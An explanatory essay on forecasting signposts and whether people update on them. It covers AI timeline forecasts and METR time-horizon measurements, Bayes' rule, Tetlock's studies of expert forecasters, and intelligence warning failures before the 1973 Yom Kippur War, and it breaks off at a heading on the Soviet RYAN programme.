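# Signposts for AI Scenarios and Whether Anyone Updates on Them

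## What a signpost is and what it means to update on one

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that would favour one account of the future over another. Intelligence services watch for signposts of an attack, companies and governments include them in long-range plans, and AI forecasters use them to argue about how fast the technology will advance. People who disagree about the next ten years can often agree on what each view predicts for the next year, write it down, and wait. Recording these predictions doesn't ensure that anyone will change their mind or their plans when the results arrive.

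"Signpost" is an established term in planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 handbook for testing military and business plans, Dewar uses it for an event or threshold that shows that an assumption behind the plan has failed or is close to failing, and that the planners must act. Dewar gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes fine weather, so a morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost, and the host can postpone the dinner or move it indoors.

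When that host comes to think rain is more likely, that is a belief update, a change in someone's stated probability or date after an observation. Moving the table is a policy update, a change in what a person, organisation or government does after an observation. Either can happen without the other. For example, a host with an awning may believe the forecast and change nothing.

Dewar's definition makes the call to act part of the signpost, but arguments about AI need to treat the two separately. A scenario describes one of several rival courses that future events could take. For example, *AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, covers AI from 2025 through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) explains that effort went into making the scenario's predictions concrete enough to be proved wrong.

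One of those predictions was a curve for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The curve supplied a signpost because horizons that kept up with it would favour *AI 2027* over slower scenarios. The threshold, the level at which a signpost counts as reached, was about four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025, according to a commenter's reading of the graph in tdo's 2025 forum thread *tdko's Shortform*.

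A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to move before the outcome people care about. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work, is a candidate because engineers should be working much faster some time before a company could do without them. A trigger is a threshold tied in advance to a stated action. AI companies' safety frameworks contain triggers under which the company applies stricter protocols if a model shows a specific dangerous capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a looser trigger, under which governments would revise their longer-range assumptions once AI substantially automated more than half of AI research.

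### What makes a signpost diagnostic

Many events that feel momentous are poor signposts. Suppose one person expects superhuman AI within two years, another expects it in thirty, and both are equally confident that next year's best model will beat this year's on most tests. When it does, neither has learned anything about who is right. An observation helps distinguish two scenarios only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the observation's probability under one scenario by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither scenario.

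An advocate of a fast scenario can easily count an event as a success because that scenario made it likely, without asking how likely the slow scenario made it. People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an event because it was improbable under both scenarios, though it can still be strong evidence if it was far more improbable under one of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5 gave forecasters a useful observation in August 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the model's time horizon at 25 minutes for 80 percent success, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. A commenter in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the steep *AI 2027* curve, since another model would have to reach nearly ten times that figure by December to match it. The result was consistent with a slower scenario. How strongly it counted against the whole *AI 2027* scenario, rather than just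 the curve, depended on how much of the scenario relied on that curve.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how far an observation should move a belief, is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability of one scenario divided by the probability of its rival, so 30 percent against 70 percent is 3 to 7. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster considers only two scenarios, a fast one at 30 percent and a slow one at 70 percent. She names a signpost and a deadline, and judges that the signpost will appear in time with probability 0.8 if the fast scenario is true and 0.4 if the slow one is. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the odds of the fast scenario go from 3:7 to 6:7. Its probability rises to 6/13, or about 46 percent, which is still lower than the slow scenario's.

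If the deadline passes with no signpost, the probability of that absence is 0.2 if the fast scenario is true and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is 1/3, so the odds fall to 1:7 and the probability of the fast scenario drops to 12.5 percent. In this example, the signpost's absence is stronger evidence than its appearance would be. Absence counts as evidence only because there was a deadline, without which a believer in the fast scenario could always keep waiting.

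*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a signpost that did not appear. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon at 50 percent success by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. Greenblatt stated the eight-hour figure in retrospect, so it is a looser signpost than a figure recorded beforehand would have been.

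### Why the next update should not be predictable

The forecaster in the worked example can also calculate, before anything happens, how likely each result is. The signpost appears with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and fails to appear with probability 0.48. Weighting her two possible later beliefs by those chances gives

0.52 × 46.2% + 0.48 × 12.5% = 24% + 6% = 30%

which is where she started. Other numbers give the same result, provided she uses them consistently. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the principle, draws the consequence that merely expecting some evidence should not shift a belief. If she feels sure that she will be at 45 percent next year whatever happens, she should be at 45 percent today.

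So a forecaster should not be able to predict which way the next update will take her on average. The last two words matter. Compare her signpost with a rarer and more dramatic one, which has probability 0.2 under the fast scenario and 0.01 under the slow:

| Signpost (probability if fast, if slow) | Result | Chance of that result | Likelihood ratio | Fast scenario afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
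| 0.8, 0.4 | appears | 52% | 2 | 46% |
| 0.8, 0.4 | does not appear | 48% | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| 0.2, 0.01 | appears | 7% | 20 | 90% |
| 0.2, 0.01 | does not appear | 93% | 0.81 | 26% |

A forecaster watching for a rare signpost can be 93 percent sure that her next update will be downward without making a mistake, because a small chance of a very large rise in her estimate balances the likely small fall. Anyone waiting for a dramatic event may therefore be right to lower their estimate each month that it doesn't happen.

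This limits what an outsider can infer from a forecaster's record. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecaster reacted too weakly each time. The small revisions could also have been balanced by a chance of a large revision in the other direction.

Another check looks at how much a belief swings. Uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the fast scenario; this is largest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a consistent forecaster, the average squared change in p equals the average fall in uncertainty, so someone who swings between 20 and 70 percent for years without becoming more certain is probably responding to noise. Both quantities are about 0.028 for the ordinary signpost and about 0.025 for the rare one. By this measure of value of information (how much an answer should improve a forecast), the rare signpost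 is no more worth watching than the ordinary one.

### Time horizon and coding uplift

Much of the recent argument about AI progress depends on two measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the first, the 50 percent time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

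The result describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works; agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do any two hours of office work, because the tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people whose times set the benchmark had little background in them, much like a new hire. Even within the test suite, the figure is an average over uneven ability. On tasks roughly as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

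By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), these measurements put the best models at about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

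A signpost about how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than one about reaching a particular horizon, such as 40 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

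A more serious criticism is that the benchmark does not track real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than paid work, so a gap is expected, but a gap this large matters to anyone who uses the horizon as a signpost for automated research.

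Coding uplift comes closer to what people want to know. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead adopted it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because they could not say what time horizon, if any, would correspond to an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how fast uplift minus 1 doubles and extrapolate. An engineer with an uplift of 1.5 would reach 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next.

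Uplift is harder to measure than to define, because engineers who choose their own tools and tasks can't be compared fairly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same job of making a training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This result compares two models on one task and doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI.

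### Three questions to ask of any case

A claim that a signpost changed somebody's mind needs evidence of what someone declared in advance, what people then observed, and who changed a belief or a policy because of it.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, answers these questions more fully than most. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record was then about five hours. In February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra's year-end guess was over 100 hours. This was a belief update, and Cotra reported no policy update with it.

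Even here, Cotra updated on more than the measurement. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the number literally. Cotra also gave weight to the fact that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and that, outside the test suite, agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game.

The "because" in the third question is hard to establish, since a change of mind that follows a signpost may owe more to other news from the same weeks, a new method, or second thoughts about old data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists several kinds of reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One was the observation that new models had done well. The authors had also switched to a revised version of METR's measure and, after looking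 again at existing data, settled on a faster doubling time. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had also cut the horizon that full automation would require from three years to one. The list doesn't show how much of the shift of about eighteen months was due to the new scores.

Seven months later the same group tied an update to one finding. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. The group now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The timing and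 the stated reason are good evidence that the estimate caused the change. But outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

An unchanged forecast after a signpost appears is just as easy to misread. Someone who was already 95 percent sure that the signpost would appear has little reason to update when it does, and someone who thinks it equally likely under both scenarios has no reason to. The clearest evidence is a conditional forecast made before the event, such as 46 percent if the signpost appears by the deadline and 12.5 percent if it does not. Anyone can then compare the update the forecast implied with the one that followed. For a policy update, the comparable evidence is a trigger recorded before the observation, or a decision document that cites the observation and changes a course the organisation had already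 set.

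## Tetlock's test of whether experts change their minds when a forecast fails

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected conditional forecasts of this kind from political experts, waited for the events, and then asked them what they now believed. He became interested in the problem in the 1980s, when he watched political advisers on the left and right explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent, according to the summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. Tetlock called what he saw an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people drew the lesson they already believed, whatever happened.

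Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* presents the results of about twenty years of measuring experts' forecasts. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from the prospects of emerging markets to the risk of war between states. Its best-known result, as LeCompte recounts in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, is that the average expert barely beat random guessing. A separate part of the project tested how experts updated their beliefs. Tetlock called the forecasts in this part reputational bets, because each expert staked some confidence in a whole way of seeing the world, and honouring the bet meant giving up that confidence if the forecast failed.

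### How the bets worked

A bet required three numbers before the event and one after it.

1. The expert stated how likely it was that her own understanding of the situation was correct, as against a rival view.
2. She stated how probable a particular outcome was if her own view was correct.
3. She stated how probable the same outcome was if the rival view was correct.
4. Once the outcome was known, she stated her confidence in her own view again.

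Tetlock compared how much an expert changed her probability with how much Bayes' rule required her to change it, given her initial probability and the two likelihoods she had supplied. An expert who should have dropped 20 points but dropped 5 made a quarter of the required update. Because the likelihoods were her own, the comparison doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of what the event showed. The test covers only changes in belief and didn't require anyone to change advice or policy.

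Suppose that in 1988 a Soviet specialist is 80 percent confident that the Communist Party is firmly in control, and 20 percent confident in the rival view that the system is already failing. She puts the chance that the party will still rule in five years at 90 percent if the first view is right and 40 percent if the second is. Had the party survived, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and her odds would have risen from 4:1 to 9:1, or 90 percent. But the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The ratio for that result is 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth, so by her own estimates her odds should fall from 4:1 to 2:3, which lowers her confidence from 80 percent to 40 percent.

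Few of Tetlock's losers moved as far as that, and how far they moved depended on how they thought. Tetlock placed his experts on a scale between two types that he borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas and criticise their own. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made 19 percent of the update that Bayes' rule required and foxes made 59 percent, LeCompte reports. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80 percent of it and foxes 60 percent. Applied to the invented specialist, those averages give the following:

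| Result | Confidence Bayes' rule requires | If she updates like the average hedgehog | If she updates like the average fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast fails | falls from 80% to 40% | falls to 72% | falls to 56% |
| Forecast comes true | rises from 80% to 90% | rises to 88% | rises to 86% |

Foxes updated too little in both directions, and by about the same proportion, so their error wasn't a bias towards their own views. A fox who consistently makes three fifths of the update they should make will still move in the right direction, but slowly.

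The hedgehogs' figures are worse than the 19 percent alone suggests. In the invented case, a hedgehog gains 8 points of confidence from a success and loses 7.6 from a failure, so if only half of such forecasts came true, her confidence would barely change on average. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would lose an average of 15 points per forecast. Hedgehogs' most confident predictions were in fact wrong more often than right.

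Some hedgehogs became more confident after their forecasts failed, according to LeCompte's summary of Tetlock's book and Collins's summary, *Expert Political judgment*. If an expert has said that a failure is more probable under the rival view, caution about the evidence cannot justify becoming more confident after that failure.

Before any evidence arrived, experts also generally erred by forecasting as though their own view were certain. The invented specialist gives her rivals a 20 percent chance of being right, so her overall forecast that the party will survive should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 percent. If she treated her own view as certain, she would say 90 percent.

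Tetlock had found a similar pattern in earlier studies that followed experts as their conditional forecasts came true or failed. His 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports that experts tended to be overconfident and to keep their beliefs after contrary evidence, especially those who preferred simple explanations and settled answers.

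### What the losers said

Experts who kept their views after a forecast failed gave reasons for doing so, and Tetlock sorted these into seven "belief system defenses".

Some experts argued that their forecast had never been properly tested. An economist who predicted that a reform programme would restore growth might say that the government never carried it out. Others accepted the test but blamed an improbable outside shock. Still others said they had been almost right. Someone who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days, would have succeeded with slightly better organisation.

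Another defence was that the forecast was wrong only on timing. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock paraphrased this as "what I predicted didn't happen, but it will happen soon". He also described people who had wrongly believed that a country had weapons of mass destruction and who called this the right mistake to make, because underestimating the weapons would have been worse. The remaining defences were that the expert had been unlucky and that politics is hopelessly unpredictable. The claim that politics is unpredictable is hard to reconcile with having just made a forecast at 90 percent.

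Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did. Tetlock said in the interview that this was partly because hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, and their supporters help them come up with excuses.

Any of the defences can be true, and Tetlock's 2002 chapter treats whether they are rational as a separate question from whether they protect an expert's confidence. If the economist made her forecast conditional on the reform and the government abandoned it, she has no need to update, because the condition was not met. The "right mistake" defence concerns a policy rather than a belief. It may have been sensible to prepare for weapons that had a 30 percent chance of existing, but that does not justify still believing in them after inspectors have found none.

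Near misses are harder to judge. If the coup came close to succeeding, the party's fall is weaker evidence about its strength than an easy collapse would have been. Tetlock therefore rescored the experts' accuracy with partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap between them. He also allowed that near misses gave hedgehogs some excuse for their reluctance to update, but the excuse was weaker because they didn't accept it from their rivals.

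This test of fairness also applies to experts who won their bets. If close calls are common in politics, some of their successes were nearly failures, and they should take less credit for those. Hedgehogs who won their bets took 80 percent of the credit they were due.

Hedgehogs also argued that evidence against a well-established belief should have to meet a high standard. This argument has some merit, but an expert with high standards should respond to good studies and ignore bad ones, and hedgehogs were less responsive than foxes to the quality of evidence against their views. All the experts, especially hedgehogs, accepted new evidence more readily when it agreed with them. Foxes reluctantly admitted to this double standard, while hedgehogs defended it.

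The timing defence is the easiest to settle in advance. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in which experts estimated the cumulative risk of events such as nuclear proliferation over 5, 10 and 25 years. Suppose an expert says a country has a 60 percent chance of building a bomb within 5 years and a 70 percent chance within 25. She has put most of the probability in the first 5 years, so if they pass without a bomb, she can't fairly claim that she always expected a delay. If she had said 10 percent and 70 percent, 5 years without a bomb would be only weak evidence against her forecast.

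The same paper proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets, and that "Lakatosian scorecards" reward those who honour their bets. The scorecards are named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who accepted that scientists may protect the core of a theory from a failed prediction if the repaired theory also predicts something new. By that standard, an expert whose forecast has failed may say "it will happen soon" if they give a new date and don't ask for another when that one passes too.

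### What experts remembered predicting

Tetlock's experts remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and their rivals' forecasts as less accurate. Hedgehogs distorted more than foxes on this measure too.

Small errors of memory can cancel most of an update. Suppose the invented Soviet specialist kept no record. She originally gave the party a 90 percent chance of surviving if she was right, but now remembers saying 70. Her rivals would have said 40, but she now remembers it as 50. The likelihood ratio for the party's fall is then 0.3 / 0.5. If she applies Bayes' rule correctly, her confidence in her own view falls from 80 percent to about 71, instead of to 40.

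Hindsight also affected how experts saw history. Hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable but to think the recent past, where their own forecasts were at stake, could easily have gone another way. When Tetlock had experts work back through the conditions at the time, they remembered their forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly.

### Objections to the result

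The experts whose forecasts failed may have been right to change their minds so little, because the probabilities they gave in advance were careless. Hedgehogs make bold predictions. If the Soviet specialist said 90 and 40 percent but really believed something closer to 70 and 50, her confidence should have fallen to about 71 percent, and the average hedgehog's fall to 72 is almost exactly right. On this reading, the mistake was in the original probabilities, and updating less than they required was a sort of correction.

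This could explain some of the losers' behaviour, but not the winners'. If 70 and 50 were her real likelihoods, the party's survival should have raised her confidence by only about 5 points, but a typical hedgehog would have raised hers by 8. An expert who discounts her stated likelihoods only when she loses is protecting her view.

*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999), a review of research on whether people resist information they don't like, argued that much of the evidence for biased learning was weaker than it looked. Two people who start with different information can read the same news and disagree more afterward without either breaking Bayes' rule, and some of the studies had not controlled for that. Tetlock's design is much less open to this criticism because it records each expert's initial beliefs and how she expected to read the evidence.

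Most of the published argument over the book has been about accuracy. In a 2011 exchange at the online magazine Cato Unbound, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that the book and a 2010 symposium in the journal *Critical Review* had already considered each of his defences. The economist Robin Hanson conceded in his contribution, *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*, that Tetlock's data were "hardly universal" and might miss ways in which hedgehogs do better, but he found it suspicious that their defenders showed no interest in helping to design a better study. Even if hedgehogs were more accurate on other questions, that wouldn't show that they had updated their beliefs on these as they had said they would.

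### Updating too much

Foxes had their own weakness. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine different ways the future might go, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, particularly if it involved change and a lot of detail. The experts' probabilities for rival scenarios then added up to well over 100 percent, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved towards the numbers they had reached during the exercise. None of these changes was a response to new events. Tetlock had limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes.

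Tetlock later helped collect a dataset large enough to test whether real forecasters lose more by revising their forecasts too little or too much. He belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could revise them at any time until the question closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 of these forecasts on almost 500 questions.

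They distinguished three aspects of updating: how often a forecaster revises her estimate, how far she moves it each time, and how often she re-enters the same number. In their example, a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She later confirms the 25, then raises it to 45, then lowers it to 9. One of her four entries is a confirmation, and her two revisions average 28 percentage points.

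The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the less skilled tended either to confirm their first judgments or to make rare, large changes. The finding about confirmations fits the reputational bets, where sticking to a first judgment also went with poor forecasting. The finding about small revisions seems to conflict with them, because Tetlock's hedgehogs made small revisions and were the book's worst forecasters.

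The two results measure the size of a revision differently. Hedgehogs' revisions were small compared with what their own numbers required, while good tournament forecasters' were small on the probability scale. The tournament forecasters also made many revisions, which can add up to a large change over several months. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who moved in small increments owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which left them less to correct, whereas those who frequently revised looked at more information and improved over time. So an inaccurate forecaster wouldn't become accurate simply by making smaller revisions.

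There is some evidence that the habit itself helps. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. The training made them more accurate, and the size of their updates accounted for part of the improvement.

The tournament also made updating easier than Tetlock's bets had. Forecasters received scores and rankings throughout each season, and the top 2 percent were named superforecasters and put in small teams together. They could lower an estimate on Syria from 45 to 40 percent without giving up a theory. The experts in the earlier study had to lose confidence in a worldview that many had probably held for years, after a single public failure and with colleagues ready to supply an excuse. Superforecasters' habits are therefore weak evidence of how a committed advocate will respond when a signpost contradicts her view.

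Atanasov and colleagues note that American intelligence training stresses the danger of responding too little to new evidence, and that this emphasis could lead analysts to respond too much.

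## Warning signs in intelligence: the 1973 war and the Soviet RYAN programme

Intelligence services have kept lists of signposts for war since the late 1940s, and have at times responded to them too little and, possibly, too much. In 1973 Israeli analysts watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather and decided that Egypt was holding an exercise. Ten years later the KGB was collecting signs of a nuclear attack that the United States was not planning.

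### How a service builds a warning system

Intelligence services call their signposts indicators. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), Cynthia Grabo dates the first lists of indicators to about 1948, when American agencies began writing down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Grabo worked on intelligence warning for the American government for three decades, and the book condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

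The lists are based on the idea that a country can't go to war without first supplying its troops, moving or at least alerting them, and giving the order. Analysts work out the steps from what any army must do, the particular army's doctrine, and what it did in its last crisis. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, American analysts revised their lists to match what they had seen. The items are narrow. Instead of a single entry for "mobilisation", a list may have a dozen for separate steps in calling up men.

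The service then assigns the items to collectors, such as embassy staff, agents and listening stations. Analysts rate each indicator at intervals, from normal to alarming, and when the ratings change they report to the people who would have to act. In practice, Grabo writes, a collector abroad tends to file the list in the safe with other documents and almost never receives a question tied to an item on it. Collectors do better when told to look for a particular thing in a particular place. For analysts, she recommends a chronology ordered by when events happened rather than when reports arrived, because several preparations that began in the same week may look unrelated until someone puts them side by side.

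A mostly blank warning list is weak evidence of peace. Even a country preparing for a major war takes only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors see only a fraction of those. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, with tanks and missile units, and no rumour of their movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West. American intelligence noticed the deployment only because the troops had to travel by ship.

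Timing is no easier to judge. Agencies once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but most gave this up. Some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in late August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May, whereas all the preparations for the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took only a few days. Grabo concludes that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning".

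### Checking that an indicator separates the scenarios

A list of everything that happens before an attack will include many things that also happen when no attack is coming. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson address this problem in their textbook on structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and catch common errors. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) distinguishes secrets, which a spy could discover, from mysteries, which a single secret report rarely settles. Indicators are mostly for mysteries, such as a leader's intentions.

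Heuer and Pherson's check uses a grid with indicators down the side and scenarios across the top. Analysts assume each scenario in turn is true and rate how likely they would be to see each indicator. They discard any indicator that has much the same rating under every scenario. This is the likelihood ratio expressed in words rather than numbers. The training slides in Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012) add that an indicator must be something collectors can observe, and raise the question of what "nervous" or "abnormal" would mean in practice.

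The grid below uses invented numbers for a country whose army is active near a neighbour's border.

| Indicator | If an attack is coming | If it is an exercise | If it is a bluff to win concessions | Likelihood ratio, attack against exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather at the border | 95% | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |
| Leaders make hostile speeches | 60% | 40% | 95% | 1.5 |
| The army cancels leave | 80% | 40% | 60% | 2 |
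| Most units receive live ammunition | 90% | 10% | 30% | 9 |

Massed troops are the easiest sign to see, but they barely help distinguish an attack from an exercise. Hostile speeches are better evidence of a bluff than of an attack. Live ammunition is the most useful sign. An analyst who has ruled out a bluff and gives an attack a 5 percent chance should raise that estimate to 32 percent on learning that most units have live ammunition.

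If she then hears that the army has cancelled leave, she should raise her estimate only slightly. An army that hands out live ammunition will probably cancel leave too, whatever it is planning, so the second report adds little evidence. Doubling the odds again, which would take her to 49 percent, would be right only if the two signs were independent. Long lists make this mistake easy, since one event can produce twenty of the signs on them.

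### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), traced the surprise to a belief known among Israeli officers as "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

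The belief had some evidence to support it. The historian Ahron Bregman, in *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993*, traces it to documents that a close aide of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat passed to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Bregman also claims that the aide became a double agent and misled Mossad about the hour of the attack, but others dispute this. The belief also sounded sensible. In the usual account, which Shalom (2024) summarises, Egypt's leaders knew that Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, assessed Egypt's position for the government in April 1973.

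So the analysts had declared a strong signpost: Egypt would not go to war without long-range air power. But Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without it. The commission found that the conception had "in practice become obsolete" by the time the armies gathered.

In the days before the attack, the research branch of military intelligence received numerous warnings. Egyptian and Syrian forces stood along both fronts in numbers and positions Israel had never seen before. The branch explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those in earlier years. On the morning of Friday 5 October it began to lose confidence, but its summary still gave war a "low probability", and even "lower than low". At about half past four the next morning, after fresh intelligence, Zeira told the army that war would begin at six that evening, but it began at two in the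 afternoon.

The exercise theory was plausible. Egypt did hold large exercises, and Israel had raised its alert that spring over a feared Egyptian attack that did not follow. Most of the Egyptian army also believed it was preparing for an exercise. Two days before the war, more than 93% of Egyptian officers did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli spy could therefore have questioned a dozen of them and heard nothing alarming.

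The mistake was to be certain of the conception. Suppose an analyst was 95 percent sure of it in September and thought that, if it was wrong, there was a one in five chance of war that autumn, which put her probability of war at 1 percent. Suppose also that the deployments of early October were 20 times as likely before a war as otherwise. Her odds of war should then rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 percent, and her confidence in the conception should fall to about 80 percent. She could still think an exercise far more likely than war and want the reserves called up. An analyst who is completely sure of the conception keeps her probability of war at zero whatever the Egyptians do, and has to find an innocent explanation for each new report.

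The commission describes behaviour close to that second analyst's. Zeira did not use extra means of collection that were available to him and might have settled the question. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack. Arye Shalev, who ran the research branch, testified that he had been flexible about the conception and ready to reassess it from time to time. The commission compared his testimony with his department's papers and his own statements from the period, and found that his assessments had never departed from the conception. Tetlock's experts similarly remembered their forecasts as better than they had been.

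Military intelligence had also promised the army that it would always give enough notice of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up of reserves. The commission found no grounds for this promise, but the army had based its defence on it. The call-up therefore depended, in effect, on one office changing its mind, and there was no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone if it did so late.

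The commission treated the policy failure separately from the mistaken belief. It held that David Elazar, the chief of staff, should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of that week, to match the forces across the lines, and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. On this view, the army could have responded to the forces it could see without first settling what Sadat intended. After the warning came, the prime minister, Golda Meir, ordered full mobilisation on Saturday morning despite the political drawbacks, and the commission praised her for it. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning succeeds or fails by degrees. Those nine and a half hours of notice are an example, since they were too few for an orderly call-up but enough to start one.

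The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira, Shalev and two other intelligence officers. It also criticised the system under which one branch of the general staff supplied the only assessment that ministers saw. Its members had the benefit of hindsight, and Grabo warns that post-mortems tend to present facts as if analysts had held them all at the time. American analysts erred too, and Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes an American post-mortem on the same war that called their assessment "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

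### RYAN and the demand for alarming reports

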